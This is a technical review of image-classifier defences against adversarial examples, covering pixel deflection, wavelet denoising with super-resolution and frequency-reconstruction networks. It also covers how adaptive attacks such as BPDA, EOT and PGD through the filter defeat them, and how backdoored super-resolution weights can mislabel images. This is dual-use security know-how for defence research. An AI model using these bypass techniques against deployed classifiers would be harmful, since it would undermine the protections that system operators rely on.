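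Maiya and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations could be imperceptible on larger datasets, contrary to the view that coarse changes are always visible. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) creates perturbations by altering a generative model's compressed representation of an image. These perturbations are concentrated near zero frequency and still transfer strongly between networks.

A filter makes a classifier robust only if the classifier still assigns the correct label after filtering, for every permitted perturbation. A proof can establish this, but only for the stated perturbation budget. Without a proof, a designer needs to test an attack that optimises through the filter and can concentrate on the frequencies it keeps, and compare it with an attack on the unfiltered classifier at the same budget. If the attack on the unfiltered classifier succeeds and the attack through the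 filter fails after a thorough search, the filter has made the attacker's task harder. Testing the low-frequency residue of an ordinary PGD perturbation is not enough, because that residue was not optimised to fool the classifier on its own.

The classifier behind the filter also has to resist changes in the frequencies the filter lets through, and training it on filtered pictures does not ensure this. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a low-pass filter in front and tested it on ordinary image corruptions. Adding the filter raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 73% to 89%, but lowered it from 82% to 69% on pictures with altered contrast, a mainly low-frequency change.

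Maiya and colleagues found that networks adversarially trained on perturbations in a given frequency band did well against attacks in the same band. Putting a high-frequency filter in front of a fully adversarially trained classifier is less promising, because the perturbations that still succeed against it have much the same spectrum as the photographs.

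## Pixel deflection with wavelet denoising (2018)

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) describes an early defence that combines pixel and frequency processing. The defence replaces up to a hundred pixels with the values of nearby ones, then denoises the whole image in the wavelet domain. The classifier needs no retraining.

"Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection" states that overwriting pixels adds mostly high-frequency noise, but that the same cannot be said of adversarial perturbations. The first purpose of the wavelet step is therefore to repair the damage done by overwriting pixels. According to the paper, this step should also weaken the perturbation, because attackers do not try to give their images natural frequency content.

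Two observations motivate the pixel step. First, classifiers tolerate ordinary noise well. Overwriting 1% of the pixels, ten times as many as the defence does, left the labels of clean pictures unchanged. Second, most attacks spread their changes over the whole picture, while the classifier relies mainly on the region containing the object. Random noise in the background should therefore disturb the perturbation more than the evidence for the correct label.

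### Choosing and replacing pixels

To find the background, the filter needs a rough idea of where the object is. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, called channels, each of which responds to some visual feature at each position. A class activation map adds these channels up, weighted by their importance for one class. At position p, the map for class c is

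A(c, p) = Σₖ w(c, k) · f(k, p)

where f(k, p) is the response of channel k at p and w(c, k) is that channel's weight for the class. High values mark the region that supports the label.

On an attacked picture the top label is probably wrong, and its map may point to the wrong place. Prakash and colleagues found that a successful attack usually changes the top label but leaves most of the other leading candidates in place. In 38% of cases the wrong label had been the network's second choice for the clean picture. They therefore combine the maps of the five most probable classes, c₁ to c₅, into a robust activation map:

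R(p) = A(c₁, p)/2 + A(c₂, p)/4 + A(c₃, p)/8 + A(c₄, p)/16 + A(c₅, p)/32

They then divide R by its largest value, so it runs from 0 to 1. The top class still supplies 16/31 (about 52%) of the total weight, so a badly misplaced map for a wrong label can distort the result. A correct label in second place gets 26%.

The filter picks a random pixel from the whole image and a random number between 0 and 1, and replaces the pixel only if its map value is below that number. A pixel with a map value of 0.9 therefore has a 10% chance of replacement when picked, and one with a value of 0.1 has a 90% chance. The replacement, called pixel deflection, copies the value of a random pixel in a square around the original. The main setting uses 100 deflections and a window of 10, which means the square extends ten pixels in each direction.

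In a 299 × 299 image, 100 deflections replace about 0.1% of the pixels, and the replacement values carry the perturbation of the pixels they were copied from. Deflection therefore leaves nearly all of the perturbation in place, so it can only work by disturbing the classifier's response to the image.

### The wavelet step and its threshold

The filter then converts the image from RGB to YCbCr, which stores brightness in one channel and colour differences in the other two. It applies the db1 wavelet transform to the channels, shrinks the coefficients by soft thresholding, inverts the transform and converts the image back to RGB. Prakash and colleagues report similar results with db2 and Haar wavelets, but db1 and Haar are the same wavelet, so only db2 is a different wavelet.

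They set the threshold with BayesShrink, a rule from image denoising. It assumes that the clean coefficients in each sub-band follow a bell-like distribution with adjustable tails, and looks for the threshold that minimises the expected squared error. A good approximation is

T = σ² / σₓ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and σₓ that of the clean coefficients in the sub-band. With σ = 0.04 and σₓ = 0.08, T is 0.0016/0.08 = 0.02. Soft thresholding then turns a coefficient of 0.05 into 0.03 and one of 0.015 into 0. In a nearly featureless sub-band with σₓ = 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.08 and removes almost everything. In a busy one with σₓ = 0.4 it falls to 0.004 and removes very little.

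Wavelet denoising removes a larger share of the error when a deflected pixel's new value is close to the original. Suppose a pixel on a flat background changes by 0.03. The change appears as 0.015 in the coarse Haar coefficient of its 2 × 2 block and as ±0.015 in each of the three detail coefficients. A threshold of 0.02 deletes the details and leaves a quarter of the squared error, spread over four pixels. If the pixel changes by 0.2 instead, each detail has a magnitude of 0.1 and shrinks only to 0.08, so about 73% of the squared error remains.

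BayesShrink adapts to the content of the picture, but with a fixed σ, a stronger perturbation lowers its threshold, so the filter removes less when it should remove more. This happens because the clean σₓ is unknown, and software normally estimates it as √(s² − σ²), where s is the standard deviation of the coefficients it receives. An unattacked sub-band with a true standard deviation of 0.08 gets a threshold of about 0.023. Adding an independent perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.06 raises s to 0.1 and lowers the threshold to about 0.017.

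### Results against an attacker who ignores the filter

Prakash and colleagues classified 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set with ResNet-50 and kept only the 76% that it labelled correctly before any attack or filtering. Every accuracy below is a percentage of those images, so a clean accuracy of 98.9% corresponds to roughly 75% of the original 1,000.

They chose the three settings (σ, the window and the number of deflections) on 300 other pictures and used the same values against every attack. All the attacks targeted the bare ResNet-50, and any wrong label counted as a success. Besides FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, they tested:

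- IGSM, another name for the basic iterative method;
- L-BFGS, an older search for the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the label;
- JSMA, which alters the pixels with the most influence on a chosen wrong label.

They left out PGD because, in their view, it did not scale well to large images.

The filter is random, so its output can differ between runs. The headline figures are based on the majority label from ten runs. The table compares them with the single-run results and with the ablation, in which Prakash and colleagues switched off parts of the filter. All values are percentages.

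| Attack | No defence | JPEG only | Wavelets only | Deflection only | Both, one run | Both, ten-run vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 49.1 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| IGSM | 14.1 | 49.1 | 31.2 | 82.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 67.8 | 61.1 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| JSMA | 25.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 95.7 | 91.5 | 97.0 |
| L-BFGS | 12.1 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 90.3 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
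| C&W | 4.8 | 85.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.7 | 98.0 |

The defence recovered much of the accuracy lost to the attacks while lowering clean accuracy only slightly, and results were similar on two other networks. On VGG-19, the ten-run vote gave 81.3% accuracy under FGSM and 97.6% under C&W. On Inception v3, it gave 87.1% and 98.5%.

The 81.5% under FGSM includes the 20% of pictures on which the attack had failed. The filter restored about 77% of the pictures on which FGSM had succeeded, which matches the destruction rate of 0.769 that Prakash and colleagues report. The same calculation for IGSM gives 81%, well below the published destruction rate of 0.927. They compared destruction rates at perturbation sizes from 0.02 to 0.06, so the IGSM images in that comparison may have come from a different setting.

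Like C&W with κ = 0, several other attacks move the image only just across the boundary between two labels. DeepFool and L-BFGS search for the smallest perturbation that works, and IGSM, as Prakash and colleagues describe it, stops as soon as the label changes. FGSM takes its full step even when a shorter one would change the label, and it has the lowest recovery in the table. When Prakash and colleagues raised the normalised size of the FGSM perturbation from 0.05 to 0.12, the ten-run vote fell from 81.5% to 70.4%. When they raised it from 0.03 to 0.09 for IGSM, the vote fell from 83.7% to 72.5%.

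Using ImageNet also makes recovery easier than the percentages suggest. Many of its thousand classes are very similar, such as the Indian and the African elephant, and an attacker who accepts any wrong label will often get that of a similar class. A slight disturbance may then be enough to restore the correct label.

### How much each domain contributes

Under FGSM, wavelet denoising alone raised accuracy from 20.0% to 40.6%, while pixel deflection alone raised it to 79.7%. Using both gave 81.5%, 1.8 points more than deflection alone. Across the six attacks, adding denoising to deflection raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.0 points. If the ablation used the same 760 or so pictures, a gain of 1.3 points means about ten more were classified correctly.

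Under C&W, each step alone reached 95.4% and the two together reached 98.0%. Voting over ten runs, rather than combining domains, accounts for this gain. A single run of the combined filter scored 92.7%, less than wavelet denoising alone. Wavelet denoising is deterministic, so it gives the same label on every run and cannot benefit from voting.

The wavelet step helps on clean pictures. Deflection alone lowered clean accuracy to 97.4%, and adding wavelets brought it back to 98.9%. This fits the first task that Prakash and colleagues gave it, repairing the damage from overwritten pixels. Clean pictures are also where wavelets have the clearest advantage over JPEG compression. Used alone, JPEG restored more labels than wavelets under every attack except C&W. After deflection, the two were nearly equal under FGSM, at 81.1% and 81.5%, but clean accuracy with JPEG was only 96.1%. JPEG rounds with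 the same table for every picture, while BayesShrink sets its threshold from the sub-band.

The activation map contributes little. Without the map or any denoising, deflection reached destruction rates of 0.735 under FGSM and 0.931 under C&W. Using the map to steer deflections towards the background raised these rates to 0.746 and 0.952, but lowered the rate under DeepFool from 0.914 to 0.911.

Most of the recovery therefore comes from overwriting a few random pixels, and results with other settings make this harder to explain. With only ten deflections, a single run of the whole filter still scored 75.7% under FGSM, compared with 40.6% for wavelets with no deflection. The FGSM perturbations differed slightly in size between the two tests (0.04 and 0.05), but accuracy without a defence was almost the same. Changing ten of some 90,000 pixels thus appears to raise accuracy by about 35 points.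 The rationale for the two steps gives no reason to expect such a large effect, and the experiment should be repeated independently.

In a single run, accuracy under FGSM peaked at 79.7% with 100 deflections, then fell to 71.7% with 1,000 and 69.1% with 10,000. With 10,000 deflections, about a ninth of the image's pixels, clean accuracy was down to 80.3%. Window size had much less effect, with accuracy under FGSM staying within three percentage points for sizes between 5 and 100.

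The source of the new pixel value made a bigger difference. Averaged over the six attacks, copying a random neighbour gave 87.5%, using the mean of the window gave 72.3%, and using the smallest or largest value gave about 64%. This suggests that the randomness of the disturbance matters more than any local removal of the attack, because the mean cancels much of the perturbation and should have done well if deflection worked by cleaning pixels.

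### Comparing thresholding rules

Prakash and colleagues also tested other thresholding rules with the same deflection step. VisuShrink uses one threshold for all sub-bands, σ√(2 log N), where N is the number of pixels. For σ = 0.04 and a picture of 299 × 299 pixels, this is about 0.19, nearly ten times the BayesShrink value in the example above. SUREShrink uses the threshold that minimises an estimate of the squared error, which can be computed without the clean picture. The table gives the accuracy of the ten-run vote with each rule, in per cent.

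| Attack | BayesShrink | SUREShrink | VisuShrink | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.1 | 96.1 | 39.5 |
| FGSM | 81.5 | 79.7 | 63.8 | 35.9 |
| IGSM | 83.7 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 42.5 |
| C&W | 98.0 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 36.8 |

BayesShrink was best throughout, including under the three attacks not shown. The results in the hard thresholding column are doubtful. At the same threshold, both rules delete the same coefficients and the soft rule also shrinks the rest, so hard thresholding cannot be the more destructive of the two, although Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which it blurred images too much. Its clean accuracy was 39.5%, no better than its accuracy under attack, which suggests that the threshold was far too high. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the rule itself.

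Deflection followed by VisuShrink scored 63.8% under FGSM, 16 points below deflection with no denoising, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. Deleting far more fine detail made the defence worse on attacked pictures, though it should have helped if the harm lay mainly in small wavelet coefficients.

### An attack through the filter

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini published *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which they used Prakash and colleagues' released code to run PGD against the filter and classifier together. They used BPDA for the pixel replacement step. With an l-infinity budget of 4/255, which they describe as stricter than the original paper's, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

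Athalye and Carlini also ran targeted attacks, which try to make the classifier return a specific wrong label, in this case chosen at random. Prakash and colleagues had left these out because they considered them harder to generate and easier to defend against. The attack succeeded for 97% of images. Because the filter is random, Athalye and Carlini counted a success only if the classifier returned the chosen label in nine runs out of ten.

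Prakash and colleagues had foreseen part of this. They warn in their introduction that attackers can easily get round a differentiable filter by taking gradients through it, and they present the new filter as non-differentiable for that reason. But an attacker needs only a roughly correct gradient, and the identity function approximates this filter unusually well. Once the filter has drawn its positions, it replaces up to 100 pixels with copies of other input pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Treating deflection as the identity therefore gives the wrong derivative at no more than 100 of about 90,000 pixels. It also ignores how the activation map shifts as the image changes, but the map only influences where those few copies fall.

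Soft thresholding is not much of an obstacle to gradient-based attacks either. A coefficient above the threshold changes one-for-one with its input, apart from the effect of small changes in the threshold, and a coefficient below it does not change. The derivative exists everywhere except at the threshold. An attacker can use this derivative to find which coefficients survive and put the perturbation in them.

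Randomness fails for a related reason. An oblivious perturbation may leave the picture so close to a decision boundary that one random draw restores the correct label. PGD through the filter keeps raising the loss of the filtered picture, and since any two draws agree on nearly all pixels, progress against one draw mostly carries over to the next. The attacker can continue until the label stays wrong whichever pixels the filter picks. Where draws differ more, the attacker can achieve the same result by averaging the gradient over several of them (EOT). Athalye and colleagues give the example of stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network and that its designers had tested with a single gradient step. Averaging over ten draws at every step reduced its accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

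The ten-run vote doesn't make the attack harder either. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a classifier's average output over all random draws is a fixed function of the picture, and that EOT attacks this function. Averaging more runs brings the system closer to that function and makes it less random. If a picture produces the attacker's label with probability 0.9 in each run, that label wins at least six votes out of ten 99.8% of the time.

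The same paper also notes, in defenders' favour, that an attacker who tests a perturbation on only one or a few draws may report a success that averaging over many runs would have reversed. A fair test therefore has to approximate the averaged classifier closely. Athalye and Carlini required success in nine runs out of ten, which largely addresses this concern for the targeted result.

### Whether security against an oblivious attacker is worth having

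The 0% is consistent with the 81.5% and 98.0% because the attackers knew different things. Prakash and colleagues used an oblivious attacker, who can see the classifier's weights but is unaware of the defence. They call the attacks white-box because the weights are visible, though the caption to their comparison with other defences calls them black-box because the defence is hidden.

Athalye and Carlini argue that security against an oblivious attacker is not useful. Carlini had helped define this attacker in earlier work as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even against it. Resisting it was never meant as evidence of security, and many published schemes had already done so. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get round it. Even in the usual black-box setting, the attacker may know that a defence exists and lack only its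 exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fall to white-box attacks tend to fall to black-box ones too.

That last argument applies fairly strongly to pixel deflection. The filter has three adjustable numbers, and one of them, the window, barely affects its accuracy. A defender therefore has little to keep secret, and an attacker who guessed the settings would probably do almost as well as one who knew them.

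People who build such filters have accepted Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its method. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) cite it in *FenceBox*, a collection of 15 preprocessing defences, when they rule out the case in which the attacker knows the model but not the defence.

The original test still has some value. Some perturbations in circulation may come from attackers who used a public copy of ResNet-50 and never considered filters, and the measured recovery is real against those. Testing against oblivious attackers also lets designers compare filters under equal conditions. In the comparison by Prakash and colleagues, their full method had a destruction rate of 0.769 under FGSM, against 0.629 for the best combination of cropping, total variance minimisation (which smooths the picture) and quilting (which rebuilds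 it from clean patches), and 0.478 for random resizing and padding.

But this ranking does not hold against an attacker who knows the defence. Pixel deflection fell to 0%, as random resizing and the strongest of the smoothing and quilting transformations had earlier, although the budgets differed. Choosing it for its higher score against oblivious attackers would therefore have given an operator no measured protection against an informed one.

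The note by Athalye and Carlini gives accuracy at only one perturbation budget, 4/255, and no figure for the undefended classifier. It therefore leaves open whether the filter forces an informed attacker to use a somewhat larger perturbation than the undefended classifier would require. Testing this would mean attacking both systems at progressively smaller budgets.

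## Wavelet denoising followed by super-resolution (2019)

In pixel deflection, the wavelet step partly repaired damage that the filter had done. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) keeps the wavelet step but replaces the random copying of pixels with a super-resolution network, a neural network trained to produce a larger, sharper version of a small picture. To do this, the network must supply fine detail that the small picture lacks.

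The filter applies soft thresholding to the wavelet coefficients, again with a BayesShrink threshold. It then passes the denoised image to EDSR, a super-resolution network with about 42 million parameters that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs. The classifier labels the enlarged image. Neither network is trained on adversarial images, and an operator can put the filter in front of an existing classifier without changing the classifier.

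### The natural-image argument

A colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels is a list of 268,203 numbers. Almost every such list looks like static, and the lists that look like photographs form a thin region called the natural image manifold. Mustafa and colleagues argue that an adversarial perturbation pushes a picture off this manifold, and that an image restoration network has learned a mapping that can bring it back. Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues (2021) explain in *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge* that super-resolution networks can do this because developers train them to match real high-resolution photographs, which teaches them to output natural-looking pictures.

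The training does not guarantee this for attacked pictures. A developer takes a sharp photograph X, shrinks it to D(X), and adjusts the network s so that s(D(X)) comes close to X. If the network recovered every X exactly, shrinking its output would return its input, so D(s(u)) = u for every training input u. Training therefore favours networks that preserve their input. If the network also preserves a slightly perturbed input, the perturbation remains after enlargement, spread over more pixels.

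A network could also return a natural-looking picture that the classifier mislabels. The argument holds only if the restored picture is close to the original photograph and on the correct side of the classifier's decision boundary, and looking natural does not ensure either.

Park, Park and colleagues (2025) offer some support for the argument in *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*. They enlarged attacked ImageNet pictures with super-resolution, shrank them back to their original size, and compared their features with those of the clean originals in VGG-19, a network often used to measure visual similarity. Super-resolution brought the attacked pictures closer to the originals at every layer they measured. They also state a proposition that enlarging and shrinking a degraded picture places it near the manifold, but it assumes an ideal super-resolution network.

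Another of Park and colleagues' experiments fits the argument less well. Repeating a true projection onto a set changes nothing, because the first projection already reaches the set. But when they applied super-resolution up to three times, each round moved the pictures further from the originals in pixel values. Robust accuracy rose and levelled off, while clean accuracy fell. The network evidently helps with attacked pictures, but it does not simply return them to the nearest natural image.

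### Removing high frequencies and adding them again

Thresholding removes fine detail and EDSR adds it, but the two stages act largely on different frequencies. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples the number of frequency coefficients. The original picture's frequencies fill the lowest quarter, where thresholding removes small details. EDSR mainly adds detail in the other three quarters, which are empty until the network fills them.

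The order matters because EDSR computes new detail from its input, and may sharpen a perturbation as it would a real edge or texture. Denoising first reduces that risk, although it cannot remove a perturbation that lies in the coarse coefficients.

Mustafa and colleagues use cosine-transform spectra to illustrate the effect on an image's frequencies. Such spectra can show that an enlarged picture contains high frequencies again, but not whether the new detail matches the original scene or whether any of it comes from the perturbation.

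Enlargement also has the simpler effect of stretching the perturbation, which requires no learned knowledge of photographs. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has a period of two pixels in the input and four in the enlarged picture. The classifier's first filters cover a fixed number of pixels, so they respond to the stretched perturbation differently from when the attacker computed it. Even an enlarger that preserved the whole perturbation could therefore weaken an oblivious attack.

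### Results against attackers who ignore the filter

Papers on this defence usually test it in what they call a grey-box setting. Bhardwaj and colleagues define this as a setting where the attacker knows the classifier completely but does not know the defence, like the oblivious attacker in earlier sections. They consider this reasonable because a third party may deploy the super-resolution network on hardware that the attacker cannot inspect. But the attacker may still know or guess that the network is there, and could download a copy because EDSR is public.

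Mustafa and colleagues claim better results than earlier defences against all popular attacks. Other groups have since tested the defence under their own conditions. In *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran the published code on 1,000 ImageNet pictures from a 2017 attack competition, with ResNet-101 as the classifier. They computed every perturbation in this test on the classifier without the defence. They call this setting white-box, while Bhardwaj and colleagues call it grey-box.

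The table gives their accuracies in per cent at three l-infinity budgets. C&W and DDN both search for a small l2 perturbation and have no fixed budget.

| Attack | No defence, 8/255 | Defended, 2/255 | Defended, 4/255 | Defended, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.8 | 64.0 | 56.6 | 43.7 |
| BIM | 0 | 65.6 | 59.1 | 53.3 |
| PGD | 0 | 68.1 | 63.4 | 49.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.1 | 63.7 | 53.5 | 38.2 |

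Under C&W, the defence raised accuracy from 0% to 70.7%, and under DDN from 1% to 70.5%. On clean pictures, it lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 73.3%. Nearly all the remaining errors under C&W are therefore ones the defence also makes on clean pictures, as one would expect from an attack that stops just across the decision boundary. The 17-point loss on clean pictures is large for a defence that must process every input.

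The defence reduced clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, from 92.9% to 45.2% on 1,000 pictures. Under FGSM at 8/255, the defended ResNet-50 scored 37.7%, compared with 44.4% without the defence. The change of image size is a likely cause, since the classifier had learned from pictures 32 pixels wide. Poor image quality does not explain the results, because another purifier kept 90.9% accuracy on clean pictures even though its output scored lower on a standard measure of structural similarity (0.884 compared with 0.901, where 1 means identical).

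Bhardwaj and colleagues tested each classifier on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that it had labelled correctly before the attack. Their full filter applies JPEG compression before the wavelet step, but they also tested it without JPEG, which is the 2019 design. In that version, with EDSR and a budget of 8/255, ResNet-50 kept 46.7% accuracy under PGD and Inception v3 kept 67.4%. Ding and colleagues' 49.3% for ResNet-101 corresponds to about 55% of the pictures that this network labels correctly without an attack. For the ResNets in both tests, an oblivious PGD attack at this budget therefore still defeats the defence on roughly half of the pictures.

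Both figures may overstate how well the defence works. Bhardwaj and colleagues probably did not run their iterative attacks at full strength. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as one-step FGSM, but their undefended ResNet-50 kept 17.1% accuracy under PGD and only 8.5% under FGSM. In Ding and colleagues' test, PGD reduced an undefended ResNet-101 to 0% with a quarter of the budget.

The defence's rank among other purifiers also depends on the test. In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Naseer, Khan and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2019 paper, compared it with their own purifier, NRP. Attacks succeeded more than three times as often against the super-resolution defence as against NRP. Ding and colleagues found the opposite ranking on ImageNet, where super-resolution averaged 59.5% accuracy and NRP 28.6%.

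### How much the super-resolution network contributes

If the natural-image argument is right, a network that restores photographs more accurately should also remove perturbations better. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this indirectly while checking whether a small device could run the defence. They replaced EDSR with much smaller networks, including FSRCNN, which has about 24,000 parameters. As a control, they also enlarged images by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block.

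The table shows percentage accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, with JPEG compression and wavelet denoising applied before each upscaling method. DI²-FGSM is an iterative attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step so that the perturbation also works on altered versions of the image.

| Classifier | Attack | No defence | Copied pixels | FSRCNN | EDSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
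| MobileNet-V2 | FGSM | 3.4 | 10.1 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 | PGD | 6.0 | 15.9 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | DI²-FGSM | 0.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| ResNet-50 | FGSM | 8.5 | 20.0 | 32.7 | 31.1 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 17.1 | 31.5 | 49.8 | 46.4 |
| ResNet-50 | DI²-FGSM | 0.2 | 20.7 | 31.2 | 30.5 |
| Inception v3 | FGSM | 25.9 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Inception v3 | PGD | 10.2 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.6 |
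| Inception v3 | DI²-FGSM | 0.5 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.4 |

EDSR restores images better than FSRCNN, whose mean squared error on a standard set of photographs was about 60% larger. Yet FSRCNN matched or beat EDSR in most of these tests, and an even smaller network with 10,600 parameters did about as well. Restoration quality in this range evidently has little to do with robustness, which counts against the simple form of the natural-image argument.

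With Inception v3, copying pixels worked almost as well as either network, so most of the recovery there must come from JPEG compression, wavelet denoising and resizing. With the other two classifiers, the networks did much better, by about 15 points for ResNet-50 under PGD. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the defence needs a learned enlarger, and leave open why the classifiers differ.

Their control, which enlarges images by copying pixels, is too crude to settle the question. Copying gives every edge a staircase outline that is rare in photographs and may itself confuse a classifier. A smooth interpolation such as bicubic enlargement, which fits curves through neighbouring pixels, would change the size without the staircase and without any learning. The comparison also omits accuracy on clean images, so it cannot show how much of copying's lower accuracy comes from damage to the picture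 and how much from surviving perturbation.

The results for DI²-FGSM support the idea that the change of size matters. This attack produces perturbations that tolerate resizing, though it does not use any information about the defence. With the EDSR filter in place, ResNet-50's accuracy was 30.5% under DI²-FGSM, compared with 46.4% under PGD. However, DI²-FGSM was also the stronger attack in this test without the defence, so resizing may not account for the whole difference.

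JPEG compression added less to EDSR than to the small networks. For ResNet-50 under APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, accuracy with EDSR was 49.09% without JPEG and 49.08% with it. With the smallest network, JPEG raised accuracy from 46.91% to 51.82%. For Inception v3 under the same attack, JPEG raised accuracy with EDSR by about 4.5 points.

Park and colleagues tested super-resolution without wavelet denoising. They enlarged each picture with ESRGAN, a network trained to produce realistic texture, and shrank it again before classification. Against PGD at 4/255, computed on the undefended ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 0% to 30.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.7%. Ding and colleagues measured 63.4% for the 2019 defence at the same budget, but the difference cannot be attributed to the wavelet step because the two tests used different classifiers and enlargers, and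 Park and colleagues' shrinking step removes both the new detail and any benefit from the change of size.

They also compared the two components directly, using each as the first step before a diffusion model that did most of the cleaning. The system kept 68.63% accuracy under PGD with wavelet denoising and 68.73% with EDSR. At least in that role, EDSR, a network with tens of millions of parameters, had no measurable advantage over wavelet thresholding.

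### Attacking the whole pipeline

Mustafa and colleagues argue that the combined filter is hard to bypass because it is not differentiable. This argument is weak for both components. Soft thresholding is no more of an obstacle here than in pixel deflection, and *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques* (2020) applies BPDA to BayesShrink denoising with the identity function as the substitute. EDSR is an ordinary convolutional network, and training it required usable gradients.

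The obstacle is mostly in the software. Mustafa and colleagues' published code runs denoising, super-resolution and the accuracy test as separate scripts that pass images to each other as files. Saving an image rounds its values to whole brightness steps, and no gradient flows from one script to the next. But an attacker can join the steps in a single program and use BPDA for the rounding. Even the much coarser rounding in JPEG compression gives little protection. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that BPDA reduced the accuracy of an Inception-v4 classifier behind a JPEG filter to 1%.

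The identity cannot stand in for a step that enlarges 299 × 299 pixels to 598 × 598, because the gradient at the enlarged picture has four times as many entries as the input. If the attacker treats the enlarger as if it only copied pixels, the gradient for each input pixel is the sum of the gradients for its four copies. Averaging the four gives the same direction, and PGD with an l-infinity budget uses only the sign, so the attacker can shrink the gradient to the size of the input and continue as usual.

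A more accurate attack would run the gradient through EDSR itself. This would take far more computation, since EDSR needs about 3,400 billion multiply-and-add operations to enlarge one ImageNet picture, while MobileNet-V2 needs about 2 billion to classify the result. An attacker might avoid most of that computation by using a tiny super-resolution network on the backward pass. This is plausible because the small networks perform the same task and give similar accuracies, but it would need testing.

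Ding and colleagues ran the simpler version of this attack on CIFAR-10, using PGD with up to 15 steps and BPDA with a downsampling operation on the backward pass. They report that the super-resolution defence's accuracy fell significantly even at a budget of 2/255. At budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, their own defence outperformed the baselines by about 10 to 50 points, and the super-resolution defence had the lowest accuracy.

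The 50-point gap mainly shows that the super-resolution defence suits CIFAR-10 badly, since it was already 40 points behind on clean images and, under oblivious PGD, 50 points behind at 4/255 and 53 at 8/255. The evidence that an informed attacker does extra harm is the fall in the defence's accuracy as the attack proceeds. The attack used a rough approximation of EDSR's gradient even though the true gradient was available, so a better attack could lower the accuracy further.

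Ding and colleagues also used HopSkipJump, an attack that relies only on the label the model returns for each query. It needs no gradient, so a non-differentiable filter does not obstruct it. They allowed up to 2,500 queries per picture and found the super-resolution defence, among others, vulnerable.

### The enlarger as a new target

Adding a neural network to the input path also gives an attacker another component to attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses gradient attacks on super-resolution networks to degrade their enlarged output. At a strength of 8/255, EDSR amplified a change of at most eight brightness steps into a typical output error of about 40 steps (reported as a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.14 dB). The paper attributes much of this amplification to the way convolutions spread a perturbation, and shows that perturbations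 computed for one super-resolution network can work on another.

Those attacks show that gradients pass through EDSR well enough to guide an attack, and that the network doesn't reliably return a perturbed picture to the set of natural images. However, they did not target a classifier, and wavelet denoising might weaken them. An attacker who optimised through the whole pipeline could look for perturbations that EDSR turns into misleading detail. The enlarged picture would then contain changes much larger than the limit on changes to the input.

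An attacker who can supply the super-resolution network does not need to alter any input images. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) describes networks with the attack built into their weights. Their enlarged images look convincing but make a later classifier return a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The attack worked with three network designs. Operators of this defence normally download a trained super-resolution network, so they have to trust its source as well as its performance.

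*SuperPure* (2025) later applied super-resolution to a different kind of attack, adversarial patches, by combining it with a step that masks suspicious pixels. It reports 58% robustness against patches scattered across the picture, compared with 0% for an earlier defence called PatchCleanser.

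## Reconstruction networks that use pixels and frequencies together (2024 and 2025)

Zhang and colleagues describe most frequency-based defences as transforming the image, filtering its high-frequency bands and transforming it back. The designer sets the filtering rule, such as a wavelet threshold. A reconstruction network instead learns which changes to undo, usually from pairs of attacked and clean images.

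*Data free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) combines the two approaches. A wavelet step keeps only the coefficients with the largest magnitudes, which removes much of the image's fine detail. The defence then uses a network to try to regenerate what is missing. As in the 2019 super-resolution defence, the network's only input is the output of the wavelet step. FDR (2024) and Trans-Defense (2025) put the frequency transform inside the network, so training determines how the network uses the pixels and frequency components.

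### FDR: a Fourier transform inside the network

Huang, Zhang and Song (2024), in *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method Based on Frequency Domain Reconstruction*, describe frequency domain reconstruction (FDR). FDR rebuilds each picture, and the classifier labels both the original and the rebuilt version. The system accepts the picture as normal if the two labels agree and flags it as adversarial if they differ. Because FDR is a detector, its published scores are not robust accuracies.

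The network first encodes the picture as feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly some visual feature occurs at each position. It applies a Fourier transform to these maps, which gives each frequency (u, v) a complex coefficient with a real part R and an imaginary part I. A learned 1 × 1 convolution then processes the two parts separately:

R′(u, v) = w₁ · R(u, v) + b₁

I′(u, v) = w₂ · I(u, v) + b₂

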